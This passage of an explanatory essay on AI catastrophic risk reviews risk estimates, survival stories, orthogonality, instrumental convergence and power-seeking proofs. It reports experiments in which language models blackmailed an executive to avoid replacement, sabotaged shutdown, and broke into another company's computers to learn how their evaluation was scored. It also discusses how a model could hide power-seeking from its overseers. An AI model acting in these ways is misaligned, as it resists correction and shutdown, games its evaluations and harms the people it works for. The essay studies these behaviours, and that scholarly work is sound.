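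In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Moderate changes across several stages are enough to produce a shift of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2 per cent.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this one tend to give answers that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event can be divided into many stages, and if each gets a moderate probability, the product will be small. His example comes from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, the stages gave Trump a chance of about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

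One surprising result doesn't discredit a method, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. The more serious problem is that the stages weren't independent. A candidate who has got through the first three has shown that the original doubts about him were mistaken, so his chances at the fourth should be much better than they looked at the start. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, so they adjust the later probabilities too little.

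Carlsmith did make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, so his calculation has no formal mistake. It is harder to judge whether he adjusted the probabilities enough, because the adjustment could go either way. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest that the safeguards were poor, which makes total disempowerment more likely. But the damage would also frighten governments into acting, which makes disempowerment less likely.

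Dung raises a separate problem, which is that the stages describe only one path. Terrorists might use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, for example, and Carlsmith's product doesn't include that. Dung therefore treats estimates of this kind as lower bounds on the total risk from AI. (A product is a lower bound only if its own factors aren't too high, of course.)

### Four ways to survive

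Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin *AI Survival Stories* with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise is about capability. The second premise is that systems that could destroy humanity would do so.

"AI Survival Stories" defends its second premise, that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, by examining how humanity might survive the next few thousand years rather than by describing a path to destruction. It identifies four main ways, which it calls survival stories. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two, people build such systems, but either the systems' goals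 keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or people can reliably detect and disable any that would (oversight).

Each survival story has its own difficulty. AI progress has been fast, and even millions of systems of merely human ability might be dangerous. A ban would need agreement among countries that are racing each other. Powerful systems may come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more capable, and a new ability may appear before anyone has a safeguard for it. This approach requires sceptics to explain why they expect humanity to survive, rather than only criticise stories of destruction.

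Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier stories have failed. The paper calculates this probability for several imaginary people.

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
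|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio between their chances of *survival*, which differ only by a factor of about three. "Destroyed" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The figures therefore leave out some kinds of disempowerment, such as a future in which AI systems govern humanity but let people run their private lives.

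Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Suppose someone gives at most an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the two plateaus occurs. To keep the risk under 5 per cent, they must then give at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. Cappelen and colleagues call this quite a strong attitude, but it is not extreme, since a person who gives alignment and oversight an even chance each arrives at exactly 75 per cent.

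Even a person with no opinion can arrive at very different probabilities of destruction. Treating each of the four stories as an even bet gives 6.25 per cent, while treating the five possible endings (the four stories and destruction) as equally likely gives 20 per cent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the structural relationships between the layers make the probability of destruction higher for an indifferent person than it first appears.

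Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of each stage of a disaster, while this method multiplies the probabilities that each survival story fails, so the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Dung argues that leaving out a survival story makes the estimate too high. For instance, many misaligned superhuman systems might keep one another in check without human oversight. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. If the pessimist also gave it a 10 per cent chance, the chance of destruction would fall from 66 to 59 per cent.

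The paper accepts that its method gives an upper bound but doubts that the bound is far too high. It compares the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. It would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. But people can make good lists of this kind because they have been to many parties, and nobody has experience of living with superhuman AI.

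Dung suggests using both methods, because a lower bound above an upper bound would show that something was wrong. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent conflict in roughly this way. Although the two calculations use different definitions and dates, it is hard to accept both.

Vredenburgh doubts that a technical plateau would make humanity safe. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become fragile and dependent on each other until a shock makes many of them fail. Weaker AI systems could do similar damage if they were widely used. Cappelen and colleagues answer that systems which caused extinction over hundreds of years would meet their definition of "extremely powerful". The four stories still hold on this reading, but a system can then count as extremely powerful because of how widely people use it rather than because of anything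 it could do alone.

The survival stories also lead to different remedies, which the bare claim that AI will be very capable does not. If oversight is the best hope, people should invest in tools for detecting dangerous systems. If a ban is the best hope, accidents may matter a great deal. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. The paper recommends being ready to use accidents to win support for a ban. Vredenburgh worries about a regulator who leaves the rules loose in the hope of an accident, which would treat the victims as a mere means. The reply is that the recommendation doesn't support causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

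### Conflict without destruction

The sharpest criticism concerns the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to build AI workers that pursue long-term goals to benefit some people over others, which would bring the systems into conflict with humans. Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people, but this alone gives us little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. To argue that they will, we would want a concrete mechanism, such as one involving nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

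Cappelen and colleagues reply that states restrain each other through deterrence, which works only between parties of roughly comparable strength. Humans might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, nation-states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. The point about deterrence is good, and it gives superior capability a definite role, since a system that nobody can hurt has one less reason not to attack. But deterrence matters only for a system that would otherwise attack, and the obedient system would not.

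The original paper also appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc thinks this is too weak, because it leaves open how much power a system would seek and what it would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. Svarc argues that to threaten the alignment story, one would have to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best option overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

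Svarc also finds the paper's evidence of alignment failures thin. In one of the paper's examples, a language model was told to evaluate an expression and first asked the user an unnecessary question. Cappelen and colleagues respond by citing more recent tests of leading models, including some in which a model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

Their main defence is that they never claimed alignment would probably fail. They claim only that the strong optimist's 90 per cent chance of alignment is too confident, which is true if instrumental convergence lowers it by even a few percentage points. This is hard to dispute but achieves very little. If the strong optimist lowers the chance of alignment from 90 to 85 per cent and changes nothing else, the chance of destruction rises from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent. Raising it to 5 per cent would take much larger cuts to the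 optimist's estimates, and justifying such a cut for alignment requires showing what a highly capable system would want and how far it would go to get it.

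## How would a system's goals turn capability into harm?

The best-known account of what a highly capable system would want, and how that could hurt people, has four steps:

1. Training produces a system that pursues some goal.
2. That goal differs from the one its developers intended.
3. Resources and continued operation would help with the goal, as they would with most goals, so the system tries to secure them.
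4. The system is capable enough to secure them even if people try to stop it.

The first three steps concern what the system is inclined to do, and the last depends on its capability. People disagree about whether AI systems can have goals, but we will assume for now that some do.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, an AI system attempts a task many times. Each attempt earns a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes two ways this can go wrong.

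In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward behaviour they don't want. One team wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for collecting points. It learned to steer in circles to keep collecting points, and never won the race.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a goal that matches the reward only in the situations it encountered during training. One system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, so it also learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

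Mistakes like these are harmless in a game. Russell imagines a larger one, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, it has given everybody on Earth several tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that the small mistakes show that large ones are likely. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument only works if systems care so little about human control that they would sacrifice it for something else, and no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to that. Many of these cases also involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand much better what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent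 computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what it would do. A system with dangerous goals and a good understanding of people would give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that a system planning to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing its plan.

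Developers could also punish any power-seeking they notice during training, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this might backfire. Power-seeking often leads to useful results, which earn reward, so the system may learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

Even careful developers might then release a dangerous system because it had behaved well in every test. Bales and colleagues add that some developers may not take the danger seriously, and that others may hurry because a competitor is about to release a similar system.

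### Could a very intelligent system have a foolish goal?

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve harmful goals as well as harmless ones. The thesis is a reply to the thought that it would be odd for a machine able to outwit humanity to devote itself to making paperclips.

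Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't rely on intelligence to correct a bad goal. This removes an objection to the claim that a capable system's goal could differ from the intended one, but it doesn't make a bad goal likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build.

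The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do and more. When they say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. But Müller and Cannon argued that a system with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

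Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Believers in AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that killing all humans would be bad. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine would realise the first two things but not the third.

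Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider changing its goal as well as any person could, but that it is unclear why it would make the change. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more.

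A machine may sometimes agree to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip-making machine unless it changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees, but still reasons entirely in terms of paperclips. Häggström concludes that both premises of the argument require only instrumental intelligence. This seems right for the premise about control, because breaking into computers and winning allies take skill but don't require an opinion about which ends are worthwhile.

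Häggström's reply assumes that a very intelligent system can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon doubt, and he admits that this is somewhat circular. He would be wrong if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He is sceptical but gives the combination some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

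Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for people. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered morally, such a machine might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

Bales and colleagues use human history to reply to Müller and Cannon. Humans have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals, yet some have threatened large parts of humanity, and reflection did not lead them to better goals.

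### Why different goals call for the same means

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

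Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid that, even though it has no fear of death and nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Bostrom compares such aims to filing a tax return, which most people do without any urge to.

A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the system would have no reason to stop unless checking had some drawback or it had another goal to pursue.

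Bostrom also describes cases where a system has weaker reasons to acquire resources or preserve itself. For a system that lacks advanced technology or has equally strong rivals, extra resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them. Software that can copy itself needn't protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

Two of the five aims, self-improvement and goal preservation, have drawn objections of their own. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't neglecting the means to anything it still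 wants.

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a system with an unintended goal would compete with people for resources. Unlike the comparison with gorillas, it gives a reason to expect machines to seek the things people need to live. A system whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi could use all the electricity it can get. But in stating the thesis, Bostrom goes from saying that something would be useful to agents to saying that they will pursue it, and critics have mostly attacked that inference.

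### A robot that can switch itself off

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for each state and represents the agent's goal. An agent acts optimally if it collects as much reward as possible.

They define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

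power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values each step compared with the step before, and the fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step. "Power" in this technical sense doesn't require power over anyone, so an agent alone in a maze can have plenty of it.

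Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to a kitchen, a study and a bedroom, and settle permanently in one of them. We know nothing about its goal, so we pick the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1.

If the robot is off, it gets the reward for being off at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. From the hallway, it can choose the room with the highest reward. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average, so the hallway has power 3/4. With n rooms, its power is n/(n + 1).

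Now suppose the robot gives as much weight to the distant future as to the present, so only where it ends up matters. It can end up in one of three rooms or switched off, and each of these four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. Switching off is therefore best for one goal in four.

| Rooms off the hallway | Power when off | Power in the hallway | Chance that switching off is best |
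|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 99 | 1/2 | 99/100 | 1/100 |

The pattern holds even if the rewards aren't picked at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be distributed among the four places in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any reward function. If we shuffle its rewards among the states, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour any single final state, such as shutdown.

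"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, keeping its rules but ignoring its usual scoring. Letting a ghost catch Pac-Man leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. So for most reward functions, including many that look nothing like the real score, it is better not to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues' result applies to agents that act optimally in a fully visible world with a finite number of states, and they point out that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complex environments. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. The result also counts every shuffle equally, although some are far more likely than others because developers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at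 other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. For example, the robot that walks into the hallway has more power than the one that switches itself off, but it hasn't taken any from the people in the house.

### Why counting goals may not predict behaviour

Thorstad thinks that the number of possible goals that favour an action is very weak evidence of whether a real agent will take it. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values the first at 1 and the second at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make a crime his top choice. That doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he didn't acquire his values by anything like a shuffle. A system that learns its values from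 reasonably well-chosen examples doesn't acquire them at random either.

His other example, which he calls Dreamland, uses the counting argument against itself. Applied to the robot above, it would mean adding 96 sheep pens to the robot's world. Once in a pen, the robot can only count sheep or move to another pen. It could now end up in any of 100 places, and if we pick the rewards at random, it ends up in a pen 96 per cent of the time. So if counting states is a good way to predict what AI systems will do, we can make them harmless by telling them about the pens. But if a sensible robot would see that one pen is much like another, the number of states doesn't matter much, and we can't infer that the robot will avoid shutdown just because "off" is a single state.

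This greatly weakens the counting argument, but the coffee example still holds. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee would avoid both the sheep pens and the off switch, because it can't get coffee in the pens or while switched off. An argument that a system would resist shutdown is therefore better if it starts from the goals the system is likely to have, rather than from all the goals it could have.

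### Would a system that could use power try to take it?

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that power would be useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he thinks the usual evidence supports only the first two. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, accept that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity.

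A defender of the argument could fairly reply that Thorstad has scruples and a misaligned system might not. The argument then depends mostly on whether training would produce a system without scruples. Instrumental convergence explains why such a system would want power, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

Even the claim about usefulness may need more care. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it depends on what counts as "promoting" a goal. If someone's kettle is certain to work, a second kettle doesn't improve their chances of a cup of tea, and it is debatable whether the second kettle promotes that goal at all.

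Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take time and he would probably fail. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

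Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational system called Sia would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts, some can be more likely than others, but each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5 per cent for four acts. So if one of the four is to switch itself off, we can't be more than 87.5 per cent confident that Sia will do something else.

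Gallow finds three biases in Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent. Sia leans towards acts whose results are more predictable, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. The three biases can also conflict. In a discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that an act that opens up more choices is part of more possible plans, but those plans tend to be less predictable. He has no idea which effect would usually be stronger.

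Gallow and Turner's group agree that a rational agent whose goal is unknown tends to keep its options open. They disagree mainly about how closely this resembles seeking power in the ordinary sense. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results assume the agent's desires are chosen at random, which is not how any developer will produce a system. The same objection applies to the positive results. Both sides would do better to study the goals that training tends to produce.

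*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more moderately that instrumental convergence contains an important truth, and that it is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A weak system that grabs resources risks having its developers notice and retrain it, so it may be better off behaving well. A system that could be sure of winning wouldn't face that risk. Greater capability could therefore make a system more inclined to seek power as well as more likely to get it.

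In response to a similar argument, Gallow says that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say that power becomes less costly for more intelligent systems unless we know what they want. A machine that hated harming people would still find a takeover very costly, however easy it was to carry out.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models will use harmful means to achieve a goal they were given. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model's assigned goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

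Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over the goal. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The results mainly concern whether a system with a goal will act to keep itself running. An ordinary business goal and a threat of replacement were enough to make most of these models do something seriously harmful. The results are weaker evidence about whether training produces unintended goals, because the researchers supplied the goal. But nobody had asked for blackmail, and some models noted in their reasoning that it was unethical before going ahead. This counts against Thorstad's view that language models'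 moral understanding makes dramatic misalignment unlikely, since those models had that understanding and didn't act on it.

The scenario was very contrived: it put the affair and the shutdown plan close together in a few emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the story in the obvious way. The Anthropic team acknowledged that the setting was artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

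In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, although the runs where the model thought the scenario was real may also have differed in other ways.

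### Sabotaging a shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in 7.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that o3 was confused by instructions to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped sabotaging it. Palisade later tested more models, and several, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite instructions not to. The rate reached 97 per cent in some conditions, but it varied a lot with the wording and position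 of the instructions, which makes any single figure hard to interpret.

The coffee argument doesn't require that models want to survive, and none of this shows that they did. A system can resist shutdown just to finish its work, and Palisade's results suggest that some models do so even when the task is trivial. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is encouraging because, if a clear instruction is enough to make a model accept shutdown, the model puts obeying that instruction ahead of finishing the task. Instrumental convergence would then give it no reason to fight its operators.

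### The motive for a real attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack had real stakes, which critics could say all these experiments lacked. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

If METR is right, the agents' motive was closer to the boat's pursuit of points than to a plan to take over the world. They were working on an assigned task and broke into someone else's computers to find out how it was scored. This is better evidence than the simulated office that systems will seek things that help them reach their goals, because nobody had scripted the break-in. It is weaker evidence that such systems would seek lasting control, which would be of little use to an agent that was only trying to find out how its work was scored. METR also inferred the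 motive from the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reveal what led it to act.

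## If the system has no goals, does the danger disappear?

The account of how goals turn capability into harm assumes that the system pursues something, and many critics reject that assumption. They raise several different objections, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

| Objection | What it denies | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, and machines have no such history | Machines will want power for its own sake | Arguments in which power is only a means to some other goal |
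| Machines have no goals in any real sense | Training produces systems that pursue things | Arguments that need only goal-like behaviour |
| Machines' goals are weak or short-term | A system would go to great lengths for its goal | Harm on the scale of a single task |
| People can build capable systems without goals | Capable systems must have goals | Danger from anyone who builds goal-directed systems anyway |

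The four objections don't refute arguments in which people misuse AI or hand it too many decisions, and none of them contradicts a stated premise of the second species argument. But the other apes suffered because of what humans wanted, so their history is a much worse guide to machines without goals.

### Would a machine want to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of AI takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) quotes him and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. LeCun says AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution, not of intelligence.

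They are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't make anything ambitious. The orthogonality thesis even supports them, because if intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with no interest in power. This is a good reply to Altman's version of the ape comparison, in which both species want to be dominant.

This reply is weaker against Russell, who doesn't assume any such urge. He argues that a machine would seek self-preservation and resources anyway, as subgoals of *any* objective people gave it. Gallow's milk-fetching robot shows that this claim is too strong. An urge can also outlast its usefulness, while a subgoal gives a machine no reason to act once the objective is met. People often chase status long after it has stopped doing them any good, but a robot that resists shutdown only to deliver coffee has no reason to resist after delivering it.

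Machines could also acquire evolved human urges, since language models learn by imitating text that people wrote. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that a system with superhuman abilities and an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger. They add that some people might build the instinct in deliberately, to make a machine seem more human or because they want machines to replace humanity. LeCun allows for this with his "unless".

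### Breeding and running wild

AI systems may also evolve. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Natural selection requires variants that pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. AI systems meet these conditions because companies try many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, even if no developer intends to build one. For example, a system that made itself hard to replace would tend to stay in use.

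The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and often choose docile ones. Customers want obedient software, so even a highly competitive market may not favour selfish systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

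The comparison with domestication is reassuring only if breeders can see what they are selecting. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A company that keeps whichever systems look most obedient in tests may get systems that are good at looking obedient rather than obedient ones. Some customers, such as armies, may not want docility.

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.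 Viruses are not clever, so this argument for AI risk doesn't depend on AI having superior ability.

Boudry agrees with the three authors about the distinction but thinks feral AI is further away than they suggest. He also finds it strange that most writers on AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, since natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures. However, the proof comes from organisms that reproduced without anyone's permission. Most AI systems run on computers whose owners decide what to copy, so the argument from selection depends on the owners losing that control.

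### What counts as having a goal?

Whether machines have goals "in any real sense" depends on what a real goal is. It could be an inner representation that guides action. Someone who wants coffee presumably has something in their brain that represents getting coffee and directs what they do. Researchers can look for something similar in an AI system using probes, simple programs that try to read information from its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour. The agent coped well when the researchers transformed its environment without making the task harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected what it did. A probe alone can't show that a system has a goal in this sense, since the system may contain information about a goal without using it to choose actions.

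Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's less demanding test, a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having one. People predict a chess program's moves by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. This works whether or not anything inside the program resembles wanting, and the program is just as hard to beat either way. For most arguments about risk, this sense of "goal" is enough, as long as the predictions also hold in the situations that matter, such as when somebody tries to switch the system off.

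The most demanding sense is that the system maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The system then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

A robot that gives a delivered parcel a utility of 1 and everything else 0 will always drive across a flower bed if that gives it a 90.1 per cent chance of delivery and the road gives it 90 per cent. Grace explains how such systems could conflict even if their aims are compatible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people may still fight over the energy needed to make them.

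No utility function fits circular preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Some writers infer that a partly goal-directed system has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and would gradually become more like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this would reliably happen. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices its inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

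### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a utility function fits the choices of 23 language models. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which it would prefer. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

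Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense."

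Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the results about human lives came partly from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but answered "No preference" for every pair when there was one. It may have learned that this is the proper answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright. But a preference that disappears whenever a neutral option is available doesn't look much like a goal that a system would go to great lengths to achieve.

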